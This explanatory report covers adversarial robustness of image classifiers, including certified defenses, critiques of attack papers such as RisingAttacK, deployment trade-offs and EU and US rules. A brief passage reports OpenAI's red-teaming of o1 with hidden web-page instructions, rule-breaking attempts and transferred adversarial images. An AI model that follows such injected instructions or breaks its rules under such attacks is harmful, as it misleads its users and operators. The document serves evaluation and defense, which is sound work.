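Sun and colleagues let a second network choose the noise level for each image. The choice must also stay the same throughout the certified region, so they certify it with smoothing too. After they trained the classifier further, certified accuracy was 45.27% at radius 0.5 and 6.65% at radius 2.0. Certifying an image on a consumer graphics card took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

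### Converting the radius to ℓ∞

An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 can't be compared directly with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If an attacker changes all d values in an image by ε, the ℓ2 size of the perturbation is ε√d. The certificate therefore covers every ℓ∞ perturbation up to R/√d:

- CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values: 0.64 / 55.4 = 0.0116, or about 2.9/255
- ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 values: 0.64 / 388 = 0.00165, or about 0.4/255

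On ImageNet, this guarantee doesn't even cover a change of 1/255. To cover the usual budget of 4/255, the ℓ2 radius would have to be about 6.1.

### The best certified accuracies

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so early smoothing methods trained classifiers specially for them. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead denoised each noisy copy with a diffusion model and then used an ordinary classifier. Running the diffusion model for one step worked better than running it for the usual many steps, which add new noise and may destroy information about the image. On ImageNet, the method raised the best certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 57% to 71.1%.

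The cleaned copies still differ from real photographs when the diffusion model misestimates the noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that causes especially harmful errors and train the classifier on the resulting images.

Certificates can also come from bounding how fast the margin can change, without noise or voting. If the margin can change by at most K for each unit of ℓ2 distance, an image with margin m is safe within a radius of m/K. Multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a valid K, but usually one much larger than necessary. Ten layers that can each double a change give K = 1,024, even if the whole network never amplifies a change by nearly that much. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this problem by building a network mainly from operations that preserve distances, such as rotations. They scaled it to 2 billion weights.

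The table lists the highest ℓ2 results from these papers.

| Dataset and radius | Source | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Work per certified image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.14 | Hu and colleagues | 81.7% | 92.7% | one forward pass |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | Carlini and colleagues | 79.3% | 91.2% | 100,000 noisy copies |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Carlini and colleagues | 65.5% | 91.2% | 100,000 noisy copies |
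| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 46.6% | 75.2% | 10,000 noisy copies |
| ImageNet, 0.14 | Hu and colleagues | 41.2% | 57.0% | one forward pass |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 79% | 10,000 noisy copies |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 64% | 79% | 10,000 noisy copies |

The last two ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so their margin of error is about 9 points either way. The 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured at radius 0.5 is more reliable because they used 1,000 images. The classifier they tested also had higher clean accuracy, at 82.8%.

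Smoothing is ahead on ImageNet, where it certifies more images than LipNeXt at more than three times the radius. Part of this lead comes from data, because the smoothing methods use large classifiers that other researchers had already trained on additional images.

The drawback is the amount of computation required. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 copies per second on a data-centre processor, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. For ImageNet, *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 images with ordinary smoothing takes over 1,500 processor-hours, or nearly two minutes each. Classifying an image without a certificate typically takes only about 100 copies, but that is still 100 times the work of an ordinary classifier. The operator can't skip the vote, because the guarantee applies to the vote and not to the network's answer on a single image.

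### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate applies to one image, one norm and one budget. The smoothing certificate of 0.64 doesn't cover every change to a single colour value, since changing one from 0 to 1 has an ℓ2 size of 1. Stickers and patches on a road sign are much larger changes. For a new image whose correct label nobody has checked, a certificate shows only that perturbations within the budget won't change the classifier's answer, which may still be wrong.

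Smoothing certificates also have a small chance of being false, because they are based on a sample of votes. The usual allowed error is 0.1% per image, so on average up to ten of 10,000 certificates could overstate the true vote share.

Verifiers have no sampling error, but they can have bugs. Many also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers, so an image very close to the decision boundary may be classified differently on different machines. The competition includes problems with hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs, and its organizers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

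Proofs can cover other kinds of change if someone can describe them as ranges of numbers. One of the competition's problem sets covers camera movement in a room, but only a shift of about a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

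## How companies and universities report robustness results

A robust accuracy or attack success rate means little without the details of the test. Research papers usually give most of these details but sometimes omit important ones, and press releases may omit nearly all of them.

### What a complete report contains

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues includes a checklist for papers that propose defenses. Its main items are also useful for reading papers about attacks:

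- The threat model. Without one, no experiment can disprove the claim. Critics have to respect it too: an adversarial example with an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 doesn't by itself refute a claim about ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5.
- Clean accuracy. If a defense refuses to classify suspicious images, the report should also give the share of ordinary images it refuses at each setting.
- The attack's settings, including the number of iterations, and how the testers chose them.
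- Evidence that the attack converged. Doubling the iterations should not raise the success rate. Hardly any real attacker could afford 100 iterations but not 1,000.
- An adaptive attack, with results for each image. If one attack breaks images 1 and 2 out of four and another breaks images 2 and 3, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both breaks 75%.
- The code and the trained network, which should be the same network that the developers tested.

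Carlini and colleagues warn against following the checklist mechanically, because a useless defense could satisfy every item while some of the strongest defenses of the time did not. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) illustrates the problem in an appendix, added after the checklist came out, that goes through it point by point. Under "threat model", the appendix lists components the defense lacks, such as a detector and a denoiser, but not what the attacker knows or may change. Under "adaptive attacks", it lists three attacks, two of which are standard.

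Tramèr and colleagues set a better example when they broke thirteen defenses. For each one, they explained how the defense works and why it might fail, then described their attacks in the order they tried them. This lets other researchers see where the original test went wrong and check each step.

### A press release and the paper behind it

In 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University released an attack called RisingAttacK, with a paper, a press release and public code. The attack is designed to control the classifier's top few labels and their order, not just the first label. For example, it might make a network rank "car", "tree" and "table", in that order, as the top labels for a photograph of a cat.

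*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) describes an attack that resembles DeepFool. At each iteration, the attack searches for the smallest change that would put the target classes in the right order if the network were linear. For a single target, it needs only seven scores, which reduces the search from 150,528 dimensions to six.

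They tested four ImageNet networks, none of them adversarially trained, on 1,000 images that all four classified correctly. The attacker had full access to the network. The table compares RisingAttacK with an earlier attack, QuadAttacK, after 60 iterations. Perturbation sizes are averages over successful attacks. The paper's ℓ1 and ℓ2 columns seem to be swapped, because it lists ℓ1 sizes smaller than the ℓ2 sizes of the same perturbations, which is impossible. The table therefore takes its ℓ2 values from the column labeled ℓ1.

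| Network and number of targets | RisingAttacK: success | ℓ2 size | QuadAttacK: success | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1 | 99.92% | 0.61 | 99.96% | 1.44 |
| ResNet-50, 30 | 66.42% | 7.03 | 20.76% | 11.81 |
| ViT-B, 5 | 57.12% | 1.17 | 99.80% | 3.64 |
| ViT-B, 10 | 99.36% | 1.99 | 91.30% | 4.52 |

Paniagua and colleagues combine success rate and perturbation size in a "figure of merit", and RisingAttacK has the best score in every comparison where at least one of the attacks works. Its score is better by a factor of 1.76 even on ViT-B with five targets, where it fails on 43% of the images and QuadAttacK fails on almost none. Paniagua and colleagues themselves caution that perturbation sizes are comparable only when success rates are similar.

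On ViT-B, the attack succeeded 57% of the time with five targets and 99% of the time with ten. An image that puts ten targets in the right order also puts the first five in the right order, so five targets should be at least as easy as ten. The lower success rate suggests that the attack's settings were poor for five targets.

The attack often had not converged. With 20 targets on ResNet-50, doubling the iterations from 30 to 60 raised its success rate from 7% to 83%. With one target, the success rate was above 99.8% after 30 iterations, but the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations still fell from 0.92 to 0.61 by iteration 60. A longer run might find smaller ones.

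NC State's press release *New Attack Can Make AI 'See' Whatever You Want* describes the attack as effective against "all of the most widely used AI computer vision systems". The researchers tested four popular public classifiers but no commercial products. The release mentions self-driving cars and X-ray machines, neither of which appears in the experiments. It gives no success rates or perturbation sizes, and mentions that the attack is white-box only in the abstract attached at the end.

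The release also states that the attack can influence "the top 20 or 30 targets" and that an altered image may look identical to the original, but these claims may not both hold for the same image. With 30 targets, the success rate after 60 iterations ranged from 41% to 95%, and the average ℓ∞ size of the perturbations ranged from 13/255 to 27/255. Paniagua and colleagues treat only perturbations below 8/255 as imperceptible.

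### What "99% attack success" means

RisingAttacK had a success rate of 99.92%, and the older attack had 99.96% on the same task. Neither attack had a fixed limit on the size of its perturbations. An attack without one should always succeed eventually, so a high success rate doesn't show that it is unusually powerful. For such attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the average or median perturbation size instead.

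RisingAttacK is an improvement by that measure, because its perturbations were less than half as large in ℓ2. They shrank less in ℓ∞, from about 2.1/255 to 1.6/255.

RisingAttacK and QuadAttacK ran for the same number of iterations, but not necessarily the same number of queries. RisingAttacK needs a gradient for every score it tracks, which means seven gradients per iteration with one target and 181 with thirty. On ResNet-50, it took 0.6 seconds per image with one target, compared with 5.3 for QuadAttacK, but 17.0 seconds with thirty targets, compared with 3.4.

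The paper reports no results on robust networks, which would be the most informative. On the most robust ImageNet network that Reznik and colleagues tested, AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255 lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 62.3%, so it succeeded on only 22% of the images the network had classified correctly. A 25% success rate for a new attack on that network, within the same budget, would be more informative than a 99% success rate on a network with no defense.

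### When a small drop in accuracy misleads

EVAISION is a tool that runs four well-known attacks from IBM's ART library. Zarras (2025), in *Testing the limits*, an article in the journal PeerJ Computer Science, used it on five undefended networks and three datasets. The article reports each attack's "impact", which is accuracy after the attack minus accuracy before it. These are the results for FGSM on CIFAR-10:

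| Network | Clean accuracy | Impact | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 39% | −24 | 15% |
| LeNet | 48% | −29 | 19% |
| Simple CNN | 61% | −43 | 18% |
| MobileNetV2 | 18% | −3 | 15% |
| VGG11 | 50% | −31 | 19% |

MobileNetV2 tied for the lowest accuracy under attack, although it lost only 3 points. It had very little accuracy to lose, because its clean accuracy was already close to the 10% that guessing would give. The simple CNN lost 43 points and was still more accurate under attack. The article gives the clean accuracies, so readers can work this out, but its discussion relies mainly on the size of the drop, which makes MobileNetV2 seem by far the most robust.

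The attack settings are a bigger problem. FGSM had a budget of 0.2, more than six times the usual one for CIFAR-10 and enough to make most of the pictures unrecognizable. PGD had a budget of 0.1 but took only 40 steps of 0.001, so it could move a pixel value by at most 0.04 from its starting point. These settings make it unsurprising that the fully connected network did better under PGD than under FGSM. The article presents this as a property of the network, but a multi-step attack that does worse than a single-step one is a standard sign of a faulty test.

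In the EVAISION test, the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed limit on perturbation size, ran for at most 10 iterations. Carlini and Wagner had used up to 10,000 for each value of their constant. The attack raised VGG11's error rate on MNIST by only 2 percentage points. The article concludes that VGG11 is highly resilient, but it is more likely that the attack stopped far too early.

Zarras acknowledges that the fixed settings may have weakened some attacks and that the study included no defenses. The code and data are public, so anyone can repeat the tests with better settings.

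### A score for attacks that training did not cover

Most reports of robust accuracy use the same kind of attack that the developers trained against. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested other kinds in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. The team of five, including two people who worked at OpenAI, trained 48 networks against eight kinds of attack, using 100 ImageNet classes. Several attacks do not fit a norm budget. One warps the image, and others add fog or snow and adjust it to cause as many errors as possible.

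To compare such different attacks, they defined a score called UAR:

UAR = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six attack strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies from adversarial training against that attack)

If the network's six accuracies add up to 210 points and the best ones add up to 350, the score is 60. The network had 60% of the accuracy that training specifically against that attack can achieve, so the score isn't the percentage of attacked images it classified correctly.

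The last column of the next table is the average score over six attacks not used to train these networks. Budgets are on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR, ℓ∞ attack | Average UAR, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Against ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Against ℓ∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Against ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

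Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4 to 16 improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered the average score on the other attacks by almost 5 points. A developer who reported only ℓ∞ results would have picked the network trained with the larger budget, even though it did worse on average against the other attacks.

Like the averages in DeepSec, this average can hide a failure. A network that scores 90 on five attacks and 0 on the sixth still averages 75. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the six attacks can't represent every possible one. OpenAI's announcement, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), was less careful and described a way to assess whether a classifier "can reliably defend" against attacks not seen in training. However, Kang and colleagues released their code, attack strengths and trained networks, so other developers can compute the score without repeating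 the compute-intensive adversarial training.

### A small image test in a study of reasoning models

OpenAI returned to adversarial images in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The study tested whether models that reason before they answer become harder to attack when they reason for longer. For many of the text attacks, the success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time increased.

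The image experiment was much smaller. It tested an image-capable version of o1 on pictures from a public set called Attack-Bard. Other researchers had altered these pictures by up to 16/255 to fool Google's Bard chatbot, so the experiment measured whether their attacks transferred to o1. The OpenAI team gave the model the list of possible labels and counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker.

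Zaremba and colleagues report that longer reasoning "consistently improves model robustness" on these pictures. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate fell only modestly, from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. The set has only 200 pictures, so each rate has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, although testing the same pictures at both levels makes the difference somewhat more certain. Longer reasoning also raised accuracy on the unaltered pictures, so part of the gain may be unrelated to robustness.

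The study includes no attack designed against o1 itself and no other perturbation budgets. Zaremba and colleagues leave stronger image attacks to future work. An attacker with access to the model's gradients would probably have done much better than 39%.

Most of the study covers text instead, including hidden instructions on web pages and attempts to make the model break its rules. In the rule-breaking tests, 40 human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. These figures show how much work an attacker has to do, but they can't be converted into a robust accuracy for images. If a developer reports an image result in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, readers need to know the budget and whether the attack was made for that model.

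McDonald and colleagues investigated why longer reasoning helped so little with images. They had three public models describe the Attack-Bard pictures and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose a label from each description. When the describing model had no adversarial training, more reasoning by Claude did not help. One such model described a picture of a water bird as a person swimming, and Claude could not identify the bird from that description, however long it reasoned. With descriptions from adversarially trained models, Claude did better at low reasoning effort than o1 had at its highest.

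In a separate test, they adversarially trained the part of an open model that processes images, and longer reasoning then helped more. They ran that evaluation 30 times to average out the randomness in the model's answers, but this doesn't remove the uncertainty from using only 200 pictures.

### Whether to release attack code

The main argument for releasing code is that other people can check the results. For *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), researchers had to rebuild seven of the ten defenses they examined because the developers did not provide code even when asked. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses from ICLR 2018 as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-examined old defenses for every ten that proposed new ones, so it is valuable to make checking easier.

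Attack code is also useful for testing new networks, which is the reason NC State gives for releasing RisingAttacK. Tianfu Wu, one of its developers, argues that people must identify a vulnerability before they can defend against it.

Attackers can also use published attack code. Paniagua and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use RisingAttacK to manipulate search results or recommendations. They also note that white-box attacks can be used to develop attacks on models whose weights are secret. The EVAISION article lists safeguards for attack tools, such as controlled access, logs of every query and limits on computing resources. But once the code is public, an attacker can remove any safeguard built into it.

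How much a release helps attackers depends on what they already have. EVAISION adds almost nothing, because its four attacks were already in ART. RisingAttacK provides smaller perturbations to people who have the network's weights, but they could already fool an undefended network almost every time. Caution is more justified for a ready-made transfer attack on commercial models, since its users don't need the weights. Its developers could reasonably warn the affected companies and give them time to respond before publishing the code.

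Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing the weights of a research defense. But a company that publishes the weights of a classifier it has deployed gives every attacker white-box access. It can avoid this by giving the weights only to trusted testers, much as RobustBench verifies networks that their developers keep private, but everyone else then has to trust the testers' results.

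## How test results enter deployment decisions

A company that deploys a classifier has to decide whether its measured robustness is good enough for the product. To decide, it needs a condition that the test result has to meet, such as a minimum accuracy. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) calls this an acceptance criterion. The right criterion depends on who might attack the product and on the consequences of its errors. Two invented products, with invented figures, show how much the criterion can vary.

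One example deployment is a filter that checks pictures on an online marketplace. Sellers upload 1,000,000 pictures a day. Of these, 10,000 advertise forbidden goods, including 2,000 that the sellers have altered to get past the filter. A second example is a camera that looks for defects in metal parts at a factory. It inspects 50,000 parts a day, of which 100 are defective, and no outsider can reach the network it runs on.

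### Choosing a threat model

The filter's attackers see only whether the marketplace accepts a picture. They can try again after a rejection and change the picture as much as they like, as long as buyers still understand it. A norm budget describes such attackers poorly. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) makes this point about real attackers in general, and adds that they have to get past a whole system, not just one model.

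To attack the camera, someone would have to enter the factory or break into its network. A person with that access could switch off the arm that removes rejected parts, which is much easier than designing an adversarial example. The company should therefore secure the building and the network, and test the camera mainly against unintended changes, such as dust on the lens, an ageing lamp or a new supplier's metal with a different shine.

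### Picking tests and setting a pass mark

The most relevant test for the filter uses forbidden pictures that sellers altered in the past. The company can add a label-only attack with 1,000 queries per picture and a transfer attack built on public models. AutoAttack is still useful for checking whether a supposedly robust model is robust at all.

Suppose the company requires the filter to catch at least 70% of altered pictures, and it catches 750 of 1,000 past evasions, or 75%. With a margin of error of about 2.7 points, the true rate is probably at least 72.3%, so the filter passes.

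However, sellers can try more than once. If a seller submits five different alterations and the filter has an independent 75% chance of catching each, at least one gets through 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). A pass mark for this filter should therefore include the number of attempts an attacker gets.

For the camera, suppose the company can tolerate missing up to 2% of defective parts. It could show the camera 1,000 parts with known defects and allow at most 12 misses. A camera with a true miss rate of 2% would pass less than 5% of the time. The company should repeat the test with a dusty lens and a dim lamp, since a good result under clean conditions would not show how well the camera works with either.

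### Weighing the lost accuracy

The company that runs the marketplace can choose between an ordinary filter and an adversarially trained one. The table shows each filter's mistakes per day.

| Mistake | Ordinary filter | Robust filter |
|---|---|---|
| Misses an unaltered forbidden picture | 5% of 8,000 = 400 | 7% of 8,000 = 560 |
| Misses an altered forbidden picture | 60% of 2,000 = 1,200 | 25% of 2,000 = 500 |
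| Blocks a permitted picture | 0.5% of 990,000 = 4,950 | 1% of 990,000 = 9,900 |

The robust filter misses 540 fewer forbidden pictures than the ordinary filter but wrongly blocks 4,950 more permitted ones. It is better only if a missed picture does more than about nine times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one. The balance also depends on how many forbidden pictures sellers alter to evade the filter. If they altered less than about 5.4% instead of 20%, the robust filter would miss more forbidden pictures than the ordinary one.

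Suppose the factory's ordinary camera misses 1 defective part a day and rejects 50 good ones, while a robust version misses 4 and rejects 250. If a rejected good part costs €10 and a missed defect costs €500, the robust version costs an extra €3,500 a day, or €875,000 over 250 working days. An attack that let every defective part through for ten days would cost about €500,000. The robust version would pay for itself only if it prevented nearly two such attacks a year.

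*VanillaBench* suggests that a company might accept a 2-point loss of clean accuracy as an "insurance premium", while a 10-point loss could make a model unusable. In the factory, even the robust camera's loss of about 0.4 points in overall accuracy can be too much, because almost nobody is in a position to attack the camera.

### Adding safeguards and retesting

Measures outside the model can reduce the risk as much as a more robust model does. If the marketplace suspends a seller after two blocked pictures, the chance of getting an altered picture through falls from 76% to 44%. Each new account gives the seller two more attempts, so the rule works better if it applies to something harder to replace, such as a bank account. New accounts also weaken an upload limit. At 100 pictures a day per account, a 1,000-query attack takes ten days with one account and half a day with twenty.

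Human reviewers can restore pictures that the filter wrongly blocks. If they spend 20 seconds on each blocked picture, they need about 74 hours a day for the ordinary filter and 105 for the robust one. If they make no mistakes, the robust filter gives the marketplace 540 more correct blocks a day with about 30 extra hours of review, or 3.4 minutes per additional correct block.

The factory could add a second sensor. If a laser gauge misses 10% of defects and its misses are independent of the camera's, the two together miss 0.1%, or one defective part every ten days. In practice both may miss the same defect, for example when a part lies at an angle.

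Both companies need to repeat their tests after changes, even if they only retrain the network. In Li and colleagues' TRADES experiments, changing only the random seed could halve a network's robust accuracy. The marketplace should also keep adding new evasions to its test set, because sellers will stop using the ones that no longer work. The factory should retest after replacing a lamp or introducing a new part. If it lets a supplier maintain the camera over the internet, it also has to reconsider the threat model.

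### What organizations actually do

Early surveys found that few organizations followed anything like this process. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2020 Microsoft study, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organizations, ten of them in cybersecurity. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, only three secured their machine-learning systems. Asked which attack would harm them most, ten organizations named poisoned training data and only two named adversarial examples. None named physical-world adversarial examples, perhaps because none of the organizations made products such as cars or drones.

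*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. Twenty-four (17.3%) had seen someone circumvent an AI system, but most of their descriptions were vague or concerned other problems, such as data breaches. Only three described evasion. One mentioned users who gamed a job-search system, and the other two mentioned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

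Practitioners who considered evasion irrelevant gave reasons similar to those that apply to the factory camera. In eleven replies they said that attackers could not reach the input data, in ten they pointed to the particular use of the system, and in seven they doubted that anyone would bother to attack. These can be good reasons, but some respondents had misunderstood the attack. In five replies they discussed training data, which evasion does not alter.

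More recent surveys suggest that interest has grown, though they are weaker evidence about practice. In Owotogbe and colleagues' 2026 survey, 128 practitioners rated 43 proposed requirements for robustness audits, and 81.2% of the ratings were favourable. But only 29 of the 128 reported monitoring robustness after deployment. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners, found that monitoring tools take extra work to learn, install and manage, which is likely one reason so few do it.

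*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. People with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. This contrast means little, because the sample is so small and the p-values, 0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for work experience in machine learning, fall just either side of the usual threshold of 0.05.

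These surveys all cover many kinds of AI system, so they cannot show how many companies test image classifiers before deploying them. People interested in security may also be more likely to answer, which would make the results look better than general practice.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Companies might neglect adversarial examples because they know too little about them, or because the threat is small. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue for the second explanation in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They maintain that actual attackers use simple tactics, so security teams have sensibly prioritized other threats.

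Apruzzese and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing website detector, which gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that had been known for decades.

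They also argue that an attacker will choose the cheapest method that works, and that expertise may be cheaper than computation. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. Real systems also have several layers. Facebook's spam detection, for example, blocks large-scale attacks in its first layers and does not respond instantly, which makes it hard for an attacker to search by trial and error.

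*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reached a similar conclusion after reviewing attacks reported as "real-world" cases. In some, academics had attacked a real system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. For such cases, the paper offers cheaper ways to limit the risk than making the model robust. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't access these systems' gradients and aren't allowed to query them, so an expensive defense against gradient attacks brings little benefit.

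However, the evidence for this view has gaps, and Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they "cannot prove it (yet)". An incident database contains only incidents that someone noticed, understood and reported. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would not have included an attack that made the detector misclassify a page with high confidence.

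A successful attack also doesn't require the target's gradients. Square Attack needs only the target's scores, and O-Attack uses gradients from public models instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker who uses no gradients would search in much the same way as a gradient attack, but would pick candidate changes at random. Such a search usually takes more attempts, but it can find the same weaknesses. Gradients therefore help a tester look more efficiently for errors that attackers without them might also find.

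The economic argument may also weaken as attacks become cheaper. In the AutoAdvExBench experiments, each attempt by a now-outdated AI agent to break a published defense cost less than $4. Once someone has built a working attack, others can use it without understanding gradients.

The argument is most convincing as advice about priorities. The marketplace should first deal with the crops, borders and overlaid text that sellers use every day, then test with gradient attacks. The argument is a poor reason to skip gradient tests altogether, because they cost little compared with running a filter that handles a million pictures a day.

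### What laws and official guidance require

Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks to an "appropriate" degree. The article lists adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, a provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They add that rules like these do not specify how to audit robustness.

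Article 15 does not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline gives two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain systems for hiring or law enforcement.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, listed in Annex I.

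A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one standard had appeared, EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). It therefore does not specify what robust accuracy would satisfy Article 15. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

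The two invented products probably would not count as high-risk. Annex III does not list marketplace filters, and a camera that only checks quality is not a safety component. The camera would be a safety component if it also stopped a press when a worker's hand came too close. Even then, most of the Act's high-risk rules would not apply to it directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, explains that the Commission must instead write those rules into the EU's machinery regulation.

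In the United States, NIST's advice is voluntary. Its 2025 report NIST AI 100-2 classifies attacks on AI systems and describes possible defenses. The defenses against evasion attacks include adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, and the report warns about their drawbacks. The international ISO/IEC 24029 series is closer to a testing manual. Its first part, from 2021, surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, and its second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to do so. The user still has to decide which property to prove and over what range of inputs.

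Rules for particular products also focus on managing risks. UN Regulation No. 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system, assess threats to each vehicle type and test their countermeasures. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled software lists model evasion among the threats a manufacturer should consider.

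None of these texts specifies an image benchmark, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. This is reasonable, since one number could hardly suit both a marketplace filter and a factory camera, but it leaves providers to choose their own test and pass mark, and they could choose ones they know they will meet. Tools such as Auto-ART link their results to sections of the AI Act and to NIST's framework, but this only organizes the evidence, because the Act contains no threshold to compare it with.

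### How well a benchmark score predicts security in use

A CIFAR-10 or ImageNet score is weak evidence about the security of a finished product, and little research has examined the connection directly. Talluri found no field studies of attacks on deployed systems among nine leading sources on robustness testing, and concluded that this makes it hard to check whether laboratory findings hold in practice. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already noted that it was unclear how the standard threat model applied to vision systems in use.

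Wang and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they tested traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars. Attacks that had transferred between academic models about half the time seldom worked on the cars, so in that case laboratory results greatly overstated the danger. Laboratory results can also understate the danger, because a benchmark covers only one kind of attack. Talluri describes a study by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most effective attack each time, the models did worse than random guessing, even though their average results had improved.

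The pictures also differ, so a network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs may differ from its robust accuracy on a marketplace's pictures of forbidden goods. For the factory camera, choosing the model with the higher robust accuracy could even be a mistake. In the fog example from RobustBench, an undefended network did far better than three adversarially trained ones. If dust on a lens has a similar effect, the undefended network would be the safer choice, even though it has no robust accuracy.

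Benchmarks are more useful at an earlier stage. They show which training methods produce models that withstand strong attacks, so the marketplace could use RobustBench to choose two or three methods, use each to train a filter on its own pictures, and compare the filters on recent evasions. A very low score is also a warning if attackers might obtain the model, because a network with 0% robust accuracy at 4/255 offers almost no resistance to someone who has its weights. A company that uses such a network has to rely on keeping the weights secret and on its other safeguards.
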